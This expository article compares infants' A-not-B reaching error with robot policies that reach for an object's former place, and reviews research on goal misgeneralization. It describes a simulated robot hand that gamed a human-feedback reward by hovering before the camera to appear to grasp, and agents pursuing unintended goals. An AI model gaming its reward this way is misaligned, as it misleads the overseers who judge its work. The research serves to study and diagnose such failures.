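But infants make the same error when nothing is hidden. *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues, 2009) describes a version with two identical wooden discs that stay in view. The experimenter waves and taps the disc at A, puts it down, and lets the infant reach. After six such trials, the experimenter waves the disc at B instead. With a three-second wait, about 80% of infants aged 8 to 10 months reach back to A.

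A mistaken belief about a hidden toy cannot explain errors in a task with no toy. But the two tasks may differ, because an infant who wants a toy has a good reason to choose B, while an infant in the disc task has no reason to prefer either disc. The disc task is strong evidence that past reaches can produce the error by themselves, but weaker evidence about what else contributes when a toy is hidden.

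### Memory, habit and teaching signals

Diamond proposed that infants make the error because they have a weak memory for where the toy went and trouble inhibiting a reach that has just been rewarded. The effect of the wait supports the first cause. The second fits the observation that some infants look at B, the correct location, while reaching to A. Gaze is not always correct, however, and Clearfield and colleagues cite several studies in which infants also keep looking at A.

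Other experiments suggest that the habit depends partly on the body. In a 2003 review, Linda Smith and Esther Thelen described infants who sat for the A trials, were stood up for the B trials, and searched correctly, as infants two or three months older do. Infants also avoided the error if they wore wrist weights on the A trials and not on the B trials, or the other way round. Because both changes helped, the effect can't be due simply to the arm being heavy or light. The simplest reading of both results is that the infant's record of reaching to A includes how the reach felt, and that this record has less influence when the body feels different. Standing an infant up might also renew its attention.

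Topál and colleagues (2008) tested whether the experimenter's behaviour causes the error. Adults who hide toys from babies usually make eye contact, smile and talk. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, errors among 10-month-olds fell from 81% to 41%. The researchers suggested that infants take the signals to mean they are being taught something general, such as "this toy belongs at A", and then apply the lesson when the toy is at B.

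The result shows that social signals matter, but why they matter is less certain. Spencer, Dineva and Smith replied in 2009 that a friendly adult may simply distract infants from the hiding place, weakening their memory of B. Their simulations reproduced the results on that assumption. The error rate was also still 41% without the signals, so many of the errors must have another cause.

### Activation over places

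Thelen, Schöner, Scheier and Smith proposed in 2001 that the error comes from competition between what an infant has just seen and where it has recently reached. Their model, a dynamic field, gives every place *x* in front of the infant an activation *u*, which measures the tendency to reach there. The infant reaches to a place when *u* at that place passes a threshold, set here at zero.

Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, writes the basic equation with a single input. Separating out the memory of past reaches gives

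τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + M(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′

The left side is how fast activation changes, with τ setting the time scale. On the right:

- −u makes activation fade when nothing sustains it.
- h is the resting level, which is below zero, so the infant does not reach without a reason.
- S is the input from the present scene: the two objects, the waving of one of them and the arrival of the box within reach.
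- M is the memory trace. It builds up at a place each time the infant reaches there, and changes little between reaches.
- The integral adds up the influence of all other places. Nearby places excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another, as the function w specifies. The function σ is close to zero for places below the threshold, so this interaction begins only once some place becomes active enough.

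Clearfield and colleagues' version also adds small random fluctuations and sets the resting level at −12. The two visible discs add 2 at each place, several reaches to A leave a trace of about 1 there, and pushing the box forward adds 9 everywhere.

Suppose that waving the disc at B leaves 8 extra units of activation there, and that after *t* seconds only a fraction e^(−t) of this remains. These two values are invented. When the box arrives, the activation at each place is

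A = −12 + 2 + 1 + 9 = 0

B = −12 + 2 + 9 + 8e^(−t) = −1 + 8e^(−t)

| Wait | Left of the cue at B | Activation at A | Activation at B | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0 | 7.0 | B |
| 1 second | 2.9 | 0 | 1.9 | B |
| 2 seconds | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | B, barely |
| 3 seconds | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | A |

The cue is at first eight times as strong as the trace at A, but it fades and the trace does not. After about 2.1 seconds they are equally strong, and from then on the infant reaches to A.

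A strong enough cue can also start activity that outlasts it, which this arithmetic leaves out. While the experimenter is waving the disc, before the box moves, activation at B is −10 plus the strength of the cue, so a cue above 10 lifts B past the threshold. Places around B then excite one another, and the activity can sustain itself through the wait. The model predicts that, when there is a wait, strengthening the cue will have little effect on errors until its strength passes 10, when errors will drop suddenly. Without a wait, errors should fall gradually as the cue gets stronger.

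### Dull cues and flashing lights

Clearfield and colleagues tested these predictions on 108 nine-month-olds. The discs all looked plain brown on the box. Their undersides were plain brown, brightly painted or fitted with flashing lights, and infants saw them only while the experimenter waved the discs. There were six groups of 18 infants, and each infant had two B trials. The table gives the share of B trials on which infants reached to A.

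| Underside of the disc | No wait | Three-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 78% | 69% |
| Stripes and polka dots | 39% | 81% |
| Flashing lights | 39% | 33% |

With a wait, errors stayed frequent for the plain and painted discs and dropped for the flashing one, as the model predicted. Without a wait, errors were half as frequent for the painted disc as for the plain one but fell no further for the flashing one, so these results fit the model less closely. The results can be compared with the model only in shape, because there was no way to tell how strong each disc was on the model's scale.

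The 78% for the plain disc with no wait was new. Earlier studies had found that infants do not err without a wait, which had suggested that the error depends on forgetting. Clearfield and colleagues conclude that even a fresh cue fails to guide the reach if it is weak enough. A supporter of the memory account could answer that infants still had to remember which disc had moved, since the two looked the same once the experimenter put them down. The 33% for the flashing disc is harder to explain if nine-month-olds are simply unable to remember or to hold back, because they could do both when the cue was striking.

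The field model overlaps a good deal with Diamond's account, since a fading cue is a weak memory and a trace at A is a habit the infant must overcome. The model's advantage is that it specifies how the cue and the trace combine, and so predicts when each will determine where the infant reaches. *Dynamic Thinking* (Schöner and Spencer, 2016) applies the model to perseveration in early childhood as well as in infancy.

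### Why younger and older infants do better

In the model, the resting level rises with age. If it were −9 instead of −12, the cue of 8 in the example would lift B to 1, past the threshold, and the activity there could last through the wait.

By the same logic, infants younger than eight months should make the error more often. But in a 2006 study by Clearfield, Diedrich, Smith and Thelen, infants of about five months reached correctly at B and began to perseverate some months later. This is probably because new reachers move differently each time, so their reaches do not add up to a consistent trace at A. On this view, the error is a by-product of progress, because an infant needs a stable reach before it can repeat one in the wrong place. The model therefore needs at least two changes with age to fit the whole course of the error, first a stronger trace and then a higher resting level.

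Moving around may cause the second change. Smith and Gasser report that individual infants stop making the error when they begin to move about by themselves. Infants who used wheeled walkers to get around three or four months before they would have moved about alone also began to search correctly earlier. Moving through a room changes an infant's view of every object in it, which could teach the infant to keep track of places without relying on its own last reach.

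### Moving the object in LIBERO

Robot policies face a simpler problem than these infants, because the object stays visible and there is no wait. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests released in October 2025, changes the household tasks of LIBERO more than the standard tests do. It moves, replaces and removes objects, and alters the instructions. Models that succeeded in more than 90% of the standard tests often saw their success rate drop to zero.

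Their examples resemble exaggerated versions of the A-not-B error. When asked to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, a policy reached for a can of soup that stood in the bottle's place. When the researchers removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air. When they changed the instruction to a string of random letters, the arm carried out the usual task.

The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, still succeeded sometimes when the object had moved up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, it succeeded in 38% of tests, while the other two models never succeeded.

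Zhou and colleagues interpret the failures as memorized movements replayed without regard to the scene. That could be right, but success rates can't confirm it, because a policy might locate the object correctly and still fail to reach it. Success rates also don't show what triggers the old movement, which could be the look of the scene or the words of the instruction.

### Two shortcuts

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks. For each task, the requested object had been in the same place in every demonstration.

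In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never closed it on the requested object. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and went to the old place in 121.

In the second test, the scene was the same as in training, but the instruction was to pick up a different object in it. Suppose the robot always picked up the butter in a scene that also contained soup, and learned to pick up the soup in other scenes, where it stood somewhere else. If the robot is then told to pick up the soup in the butter scene, the gripper can go to the butter, to where the soup stood in the other scenes, or to the soup itself.

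| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models followed what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, in which the arm does whatever it usually did in that scene. The other three followed an instruction shortcut, in which the arm responds to the words "the soup" by going to where the soup used to be. A shortcut here is a cue that predicted the right action in training and that the policy follows even when the cue no longer predicts it. Both shortcuts send the arm to the same place in the first test, so that test alone could not have told them apart.

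### Attention to the right object

These models process the camera images, the instruction and the planned movement as small units called tokens. In an operation called attention, each token draws different amounts of information from the others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much information the tokens for an object's name drew from each part of the main camera's image.

In π0.5, the name drew on the part of the image that contained the moved object 6.4 times as much as on an average part. In the other four models measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. All three π models were built from a vision-language model that also linked names to moved objects. π0.5 kept this link, but π0 and π0-FAST lost it during their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO demonstrations.

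So π0.5 had information about where the object was, yet usually reached for the old place. Attention to information does not prove that a model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. In the first, image tokens take in the object's name, and the movement tokens then draw on the image tokens. In the second, the movement tokens draw on the instruction directly. They blocked one route at a time and left the image and the instruction unchanged.

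They also made a stricter count that excluded reaches in two of the five tasks. In those tasks, the swap had put the requested object where other objects stood in training, so the arm could have gone there by repeating a movement from training. On the stricter count, the uncut model's total was 29 of 200.

| Route cut in π0.5 | Reached the moved object, strict count | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
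|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The last column can exceed the strict count because it covers all five tasks. Cutting the route through the image eliminated the correct reaches, so the model had been using that route to make them. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the correct reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm back to the old place. With both routes cut, the instruction could not affect the movement, but the gripper still closed at one of the two places used in training in 160 of 200 episodes. The look of the scene alone therefore seems to draw the arm to those places, even in a model that mostly follows the instruction.

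In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. It had learned two ways to reach the same place, and nothing in training favored the one that depends on where the object is now.

By the strict count, neither cut got π0 to reach for the moved object even once. π0 makes the same error as π0.5 but for a different reason. Its link between names and objects is too weak to guide the arm.

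### Correcting the reach

Cutting the direct route still left most reaches wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the other one. π0.5 produces each chunk of movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step the model computes a velocity *v*, the direction and size of the next adjustment. The researchers computed it again with each route cut. The differences measure what each route contributes:

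v_image = v − v(image route cut)

v_direct = v − v(direct route cut)

corrected velocity = v + 5 × v_image − v_direct

Take a single direction, with positive numbers leading towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place, and suppose that v is −2. If v is −2.6 with the image route cut and −0.5 with the direct route cut, the contributions are +0.6 and −1.5. Removing the direct contribution leaves −0.5, which still leads the wrong way. The full correction gives −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5, which leads to the object. (All these numbers are invented.)

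On the ten LIBERO-PRO tasks of this kind, the correction raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. The correction needed no further training, and the model was not given the object's position. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each computation took about 50% longer.

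The researchers had also used some of the test episodes to choose the factor of 5, so the fairer estimate of the gain comes from episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used for that choice. On these, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. The gain also varied between objects. π0.5 reached the moved milk in none of 50 attempts without the correction and in 46 with it, but the correction did nothing for the barbecue sauce in the same test. When processing the sauce's name, the model did not draw on the right part of the image, so the correction had nothing useful to amplify. Applied to π0, the correction produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

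An older method that strengthens the effect of the whole instruction can make the problem worse. With it, π0.5's reaches to the moved soup fell from 21 of 50 to 5, and most of the others went to the butter that stood in the soup's old place. Strengthening the instruction does not help if the word "soup" sends the robot to the wrong spot.

The correction still often failed when the object had moved far. In another group of tasks, π0.5 without the correction reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm. The correction raised the rate for these farther objects to 50%. When the researchers replaced the model's own signal with a push in the true direction of the object, the rate rose to 81%. The arm could therefore make most of these reaches, but the model's own signal about where to go was too weak.

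### Where the likeness ends

In both the field model and π0.5, information about where the object is now competes with a record of past action, and the stronger one determines the reach. Changing the strength of either one affects the error. Flashing lights strengthen the cue at B for an infant, much as amplifying the image route strengthens the visual cue for π0.5. Standing an infant up seems to weaken the record of A, as cutting the direct route weakens π0.5's record of past action.

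An infant builds its record within minutes, from about six of its own reaches. The robot's record comes from people's demonstrations and is fixed in its weights, so it does not change during a test, however often the gripper misses. Infants usually need a wait or a dull cue before they reach for the old place, whereas the policies do so with the object in full view. Infants also outgrow the error by about their first birthday without anyone setting out to correct it, while a policy stays the same until an engineer retrains it or changes how it runs.

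Infants who look at B while reaching to A resemble π0.5, whose attention follows the object while its arm does not. But an infant's gaze is a movement that it could have directed elsewhere, whereas attention in a network is a step in a calculation. The experiments on π0.5 show that a habit can override the right information even when a learner uses it, but they cannot show that this happens in infants, because no experimenter can cut one route in an infant and leave the other intact.

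### Tests that the infant experiments suggest

Several of the infant experiments could be adapted for robots. The predictions below are inferences from the infant findings and have weaker support than the results above.

The closest counterpart to the A-not-B task would need a policy that takes its own recent experience as input, as GEN-1.5 does with the last 30 seconds. Engineers could let it pick up an object from A two or three times, then move the object to B in view of the camera. In a comparison condition, the earlier pickups would come from several different places. If recent actions compete with what the camera currently shows, the policy should reach for A more often after repeated pickups from A than after the varied ones. Its weights would be the same in both conditions, so the difference could come only from the recent experience in its input. Engineers could also cover both places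 for a few seconds before the reach to test whether a delay makes the error more likely, as it does in infants.

A second test would change the arm's starting pose, as Smith and Thelen changed infants' posture. From the new pose, a policy that has stored a movement should send the gripper somewhere new, while one that has stored a place should still send it to the old location. Fei and colleagues found that most policies fail from a new pose, but they measured only success, which is low in either case. Recording where the gripper first closes would show whether the policy had stored a movement or a place.

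Researchers could also make the moved object more noticeable by waving it or shining a light on it before the robot starts. This should help π0.5 more than π0, because π0 has only a weak link between the object's name and its image for the light to strengthen. The gripper might move toward a lit object whatever the instruction says, so the test would need episodes in which the light shines on an object the instruction doesn't name.

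Finally, the findings on five-month-olds suggest varying how consistently the object appears at A during training. Engineers could train several policies on 50 demonstrations each, with the object at A in all 50, in 45 or in 25, and scattered over the table in the rest. The policies should return to A less often as the share of demonstrations there falls. If five scattered demonstrations prevented most of these returns, engineers could avoid most of the errors with little extra work by moving the object in every tenth demonstration.

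## Skilled action towards the wrong goal

A robot that reaches smoothly to where the soup used to be and grasps the butter now standing there has moved skillfully but picked up the wrong object. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Toddlers sometimes do something similar, such as trying to climb into a toy car far too small for them. The mistake is easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether the goal, a habit or the learner's perception caused it, and each calls for a different remedy.

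### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations came from simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a policy that controls the character. Every training level was different, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

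The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this error because a character running right often hits a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the moved coin in about 59% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, so the trained agent may not have been seeking the coin.

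During training, moving right, reaching the end wall and getting the coin always went together. Langosco and colleagues separated moving right from reaching the wall by letting the character pass through it. The character kept going right in all 114 cases, but the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The part that chose the character's moves had learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to predict reward from closeness to the wall.

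In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on which of the two the researchers intended it to follow.

The agent pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Small shifts helped less. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right-hand corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area during training. For a robot, this suggests that a few demonstrations with a cup far from its usual place may help much more than moving the cup a few centimetres between demonstrations.

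### Lost ability and badly specified rewards

A robot can fail in a new situation without having a wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the system still has the abilities that the intended goal needs and its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as able to do a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch, though they call this definition provisional.

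The researchers' main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost ability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle. Although its input included the points, it lost so many at the wrong spheres that it would have scored better by doing nothing.

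A lack of skill and a wrong goal can call for opposite remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions usually make such an agent more competent, but they also make it better at reaching a wrong goal if it has one. Likewise, a firmer grip helps a robot only if it has gone to the right object.

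Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in a new situation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a policy that follows some rule without pursuing a goal. η is the weight that each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward and p_agent is larger than p_device. The researchers tested this on a small grid where a policy had learned to move from one square to another. In the table, a smaller number means a better fit.

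| Behaviour in the new situation | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal's new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Walks to the goal's old square | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Knows one route and gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |

By this test, a robot that goes to a cup's old place from any starting position has the wrong goal, while a robot that can only replay one arm movement has lost its ability. The two could look identical in a single video. The calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small environments, but the idea of changing the starting position also applies to real robots.

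A badly specified reward is a different problem. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. A network learned to predict which clips people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

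The hand earned a high reward for behaviour that nobody wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent did not earn the reward its designers had correctly defined. An engineer can tell the two problems apart by checking how the behaviour scores on the original reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen together. For example, if the object had always been in the same place, the hand might have learned to hover there even after somebody moved the object.

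### When a reward loses its value

Psychologists have a stricter test of whether an action serves a goal, called outcome devaluation. A learner first learns that an action brings a reward. The experimenter then makes the reward less attractive, away from where the learner practised, and finally tests whether the learner still performs the action. The experimenter gives no reward in this last stage, because otherwise the learner could discover that the action now leads to something unpleasant.

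In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats pressed a lever for food that the experimenter later paired with illness. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses then pressed less, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as before. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned pressing into a habit that the lever triggered whether or not the rat still wanted the food.

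Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for young children in 2008. The children moved pictures on a touchscreen to play clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then repeated one cartoon until the children preferred the other, and let them move the pictures again without playing any clips. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, report that children of all ages learned both actions and came to prefer the cartoon that had not been repeated. Children aged 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months favoured the action that had played it, but those aged 16 to 27 months did not.

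Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal directedness and decision making in infants*, used a simpler task and raised the reward's value instead of lowering it. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box. The researchers then made the object more valuable to some children, and later the object disappeared. At 24 months, these children were more likely to press the button than children for whom the object's value had not changed. At 14 and 19 months, the change in value made no difference.

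An infant who fails the test may be acting from habit, but Kenward and colleagues leave two other explanations open. The younger infants might not have learned exactly what the button did, or they might not have come to want the object more. Jacquey and colleagues report that all three age groups learned the action and responded to the object's new value. The younger infants may therefore have had the knowledge and the desire but not combined them, which is Kenward and colleagues' third explanation.

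The kind of practice matters as well as age. In a later touchscreen experiment, 42 children aged three and four learned that touching a red butterfly played one cartoon and touching a green butterfly played another. Half always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw one at a time. All the children watched about ten clips of each cartoon, then watched one cartoon's clips five times over. In the test, both butterflies were on the screen, but touching them played nothing. The children who had practised choosing touched the butterfly for the repeated cartoon less than the other one, while those who had never had a choice showed no preference.

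The children without practice at choosing touched the butterfly for the fresh cartoon about as often as the other group did (0.32 times a second compared with 0.35), so the new screen with two butterflies had not simply put them off. A better explanation is that children who can choose also learn what happens when they leave a butterfly alone, which ties each action more firmly to its own result.

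Evidence about habits in adults is less secure than the rat experiments suggest. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments in which repetition failed to make people's actions more habitual. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers can also mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they do not make the reward unattractive enough. For example, a child who still likes the repeated cartoon has a reason to keep asking for it, so the request isn't evidence of a habit.

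### Toy cars and needless steps

Psychologists call it a scale error when a child tries to get into a toy car. In 2004 Judy DeLoache, David Uttal and Karl Rosengren let 54 children aged 18 to 30 months play with a slide, a chair and a car big enough for them to use, then secretly replaced these with miniature copies. Twenty-five of the children seriously tried at least once to use a miniature as if it were full-sized, for example by sitting on the tiny chair or pushing a foot into the toy car.

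The children often used their hands precisely, opening the car's tiny door before trying to force a foot through it. DeLoache and her co-authors concluded that the children saw the car's size correctly but used it only to guide their movements. On this account, habit and perception are both involved, because recognizing a car triggers the usual plan of getting in, and information about its size arrives too late or too weakly to stop it.

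A rival explanation is that toddlers misjudge the size of their own bodies, since they also try to squeeze through gaps that are too narrow and to put on dolls' clothes. This may contribute, but it cannot explain every case, because toddlers also try to put dolls into beds that are much too small. Pretending could explain some cases too, so researchers count only attempts that look serious.

Older children make what looks like a different kind of mistake. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included needless steps, such as poking a stick into a hole at the top. When the box was transparent, making it visible that the stick did nothing there, the chimpanzees mostly left that step out, but the children kept copying it, which psychologists call overimitation.

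Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children who watch an adult do something deliberately come to believe that the action helps. In their experiments, children kept copying unnecessary steps even after the researchers told them not to. If this account is right, the child has the correct goal but a false belief about how to achieve it.

Other researchers think that children copy to do things the way people around them do. Preschoolers sometimes protest when a puppet gets the reward but skips the needless steps. They would have little reason to protest if they cared only about opening the box. On this view, copying the needless steps is not a mistake, because the child wants both to open the box and to do it the way others do, and the experimenter considered only the first goal.

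A policy trained by imitation also copies needless steps. Neither explanation is needed to account for this, because training gives a useless movement that appears in every demonstration as much weight as the grasp.

### When the scene gives the task away

The children who saw one butterfly at a time had nothing to decide. Many robot demonstrations also leave nothing to decide, because it is convenient to set up a scene once and record the same task in it many times. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences by training a vision-language-action model with its instructions hidden. Across 24 household tasks, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. On LIBERO, the result depended on how many tasks shared a scene.

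| LIBERO tests | Tasks per scene | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The Goal tests use ten instructions in one scene. A robot that did each task as well as the fully trained model, but picked which one to do at random, would succeed about 9.7% of the time. The model without instructions scored almost exactly that, which suggests that it could do the tasks but could not determine which one to do.

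Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the robot's action *a* and the instruction *ℓ* reveal about each other once the image *v* is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is when only the image is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, and the policy can fit the training data without using the instruction. If each scene came with ten equally common instructions, the right side would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

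These experiments show that a policy could do the tasks without instructions, but they don't show that a normally trained policy ignores instructions. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language, and makes the broader point that success at a task reflects the whole system. A gain may therefore come from better vision or more data rather than from language. Comparisons in 85 of the papers separated the claimed contribution of language from its main rival explanation.

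To get the model to use the instruction, Lian and colleagues also rewarded it during training for actions from which the instruction could be guessed. On simulated tasks that looked unlike the training data, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The model without instructions had scored close to zero on those tasks.

Training a robot on several tasks in one scene partly resembles the choice that helped the preschoolers, but the children decided freely what to do, whereas the robot follows an instruction. Such training can teach a policy to follow instructions without teaching it to pick an action for its result.

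### Removing the cue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, deliberately created the ambiguity. They trained models on two LIBERO tasks in which the robot had to pick up a bowl from different places, and filmed each task from its own camera angle. They then swapped the pairings, giving the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. They counted a model as following the camera angle if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that belonged with that angle.

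They also tested a training method called task scrubbing, which works as follows:

1. A small extra network tries to tell from the processed image which task the robot is doing.
2. Training adjusts this network to guess better.
3. At the same time, training adjusts the image-processing part of the model to make the guess harder.
4. The visual signs of the task therefore keep changing, and the instruction becomes the steadier guide to which action is right.

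Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Followed the camera cue | Did the requested task | Did it with the usual camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Normal | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 0% | 48% | 69% |
| π0.5 | Normal | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | Normal | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 0% | 73% | 74% |

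The normally trained π0 and SmolVLA both failed most of the crossed tests. Their success rates alone would look similar, but they failed for different reasons. π0 went to the wrong bowl, so it had the wrong goal. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never went to the wrong bowl but still failed nine times out of ten, which looks more like a loss of ability.

Scrubbing worked less reliably on π0.5. After one of the three training runs, the model still followed the cue about 90% of the time. π0.5 also became worse at the familiar pairings. On a real two-armed robot, the cues were the colour of a cup and a towel in the background. One variant of SmolVLA went from failing every crossed test to passing them all, though the researchers trained only one copy for each condition.

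Scrubbing made the cue less useful during training but did not erase it, because the researchers could still work out the task from the image features afterward. All the experiments involved only two tasks, and nobody knows how well the method would work with hundreds.

### Blocks that nobody asked to have sorted

GEN-1.5, the model that can attempt a task after one demonstration, has shown a more puzzling change of goal. Generalist further trained versions of it only to put one block into one bowl, but some of them sometimes began sorting blocks by colour or category. The company presents this as a kind of physical common sense.

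It could also be goal misgeneralization, since the robot handles the blocks well but does something nobody requested. However, the demonstrations showed one block and one bowl, so they didn't specify what the robot should do with more. GEN-1.5's earlier training included people working in homes and warehouses, where they often sort things, and the robot's behavior may come from that training. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the user wanted.

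The company gives no figures for how often the sorting happened, and a few striking videos could mislead. A robot that drops six blocks of two colours into two bowls at random will separate the colours perfectly in one trial out of 32, on average. Counting how often the colours were separated across all trials would show whether the model sorts more often than chance.

### Failures of ability in capable agents

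Robots fail for many reasons besides wrong goals. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models that process images and text on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases. In the 182 manipulation tasks, the models controlled simulated robots by issuing movements or choosing ready-made skills. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 47.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 44.0%, and the weakest model scored 9.3%.

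Many failures came after a good start. Some agents moved the gripper precisely but failed to grasp the object or lost it on the way. Others stopped too early, for instance after telling a robot to sit but before checking that it had. These agents had apparently understood the task, so changing their goal would not have helped.

A perception error is easy to mistake for a wrong goal. One agent that should have put an object in a basin placed it on the surrounding fixture. It may have had the right goal but misjudged which part of the image was the basin. Asking the agent to point to the basin before it acts would help to distinguish the two errors. If it points to the wrong place, its perception is at fault.

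### Telling the faults apart

The experiments suggest a procedure in four steps.

1. *Separate the cues.* List everything that always went together in training, such as the object, its place, the background and the wording. Then build tests that change one at a time.
2. *Check that the skill survives.* Put the robot in a position from which the requested task should be easy, and see whether it can finish.
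3. *See which cue the behaviour follows.* Record where the gripper goes and what it closes on, as well as whether the task succeeds.
4. *Change the value of the outcome.* Make the usual result unwanted without showing the robot a new action, and see whether it acts differently.

If the robot fails step 2, it has lost an ability or never had it, and the later steps will be hard to interpret. If it still has the skill but its behaviour consistently follows the wrong cue, the failure fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. Step 4 then shows whether the policy chooses the action because of its result.

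Researchers have already applied part of this procedure to a policy that returns to an object's old place. Zhang, Li and colleagues separated the cues in experiments on π0.5 by moving objects and changing instructions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the second step in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*. They gave π0.5 familiar tasks with one element changed, such as a different object to pick up, and found that it often went to the object from the original task. They then had a separate program move the gripper to a suitable position near the right object before π0.5 took over. The grasping success rate rose from 64.5% to 95.8% on eight such tasks.

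If π0.5 grasps equally well however it reaches an object, these figures imply that it reached the right object by itself about two-thirds of the time (0.645 ÷ 0.958 = 0.67), and that most of its failures were errors about where to go. The program could not have done the grasping alone. In the full version of the system, success over 16 tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1% when a simple routine that lowered and closed the gripper replaced π0.5 at the end.

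*Correcting Where, Preserving How* reports that π0.5 succeeded at 15% of changed tasks on a real robot arm when it ran alone, and 90% with help from a program. That help is substantial, because the program needs the objects' locations and uses the original demonstrations to determine how to approach them.

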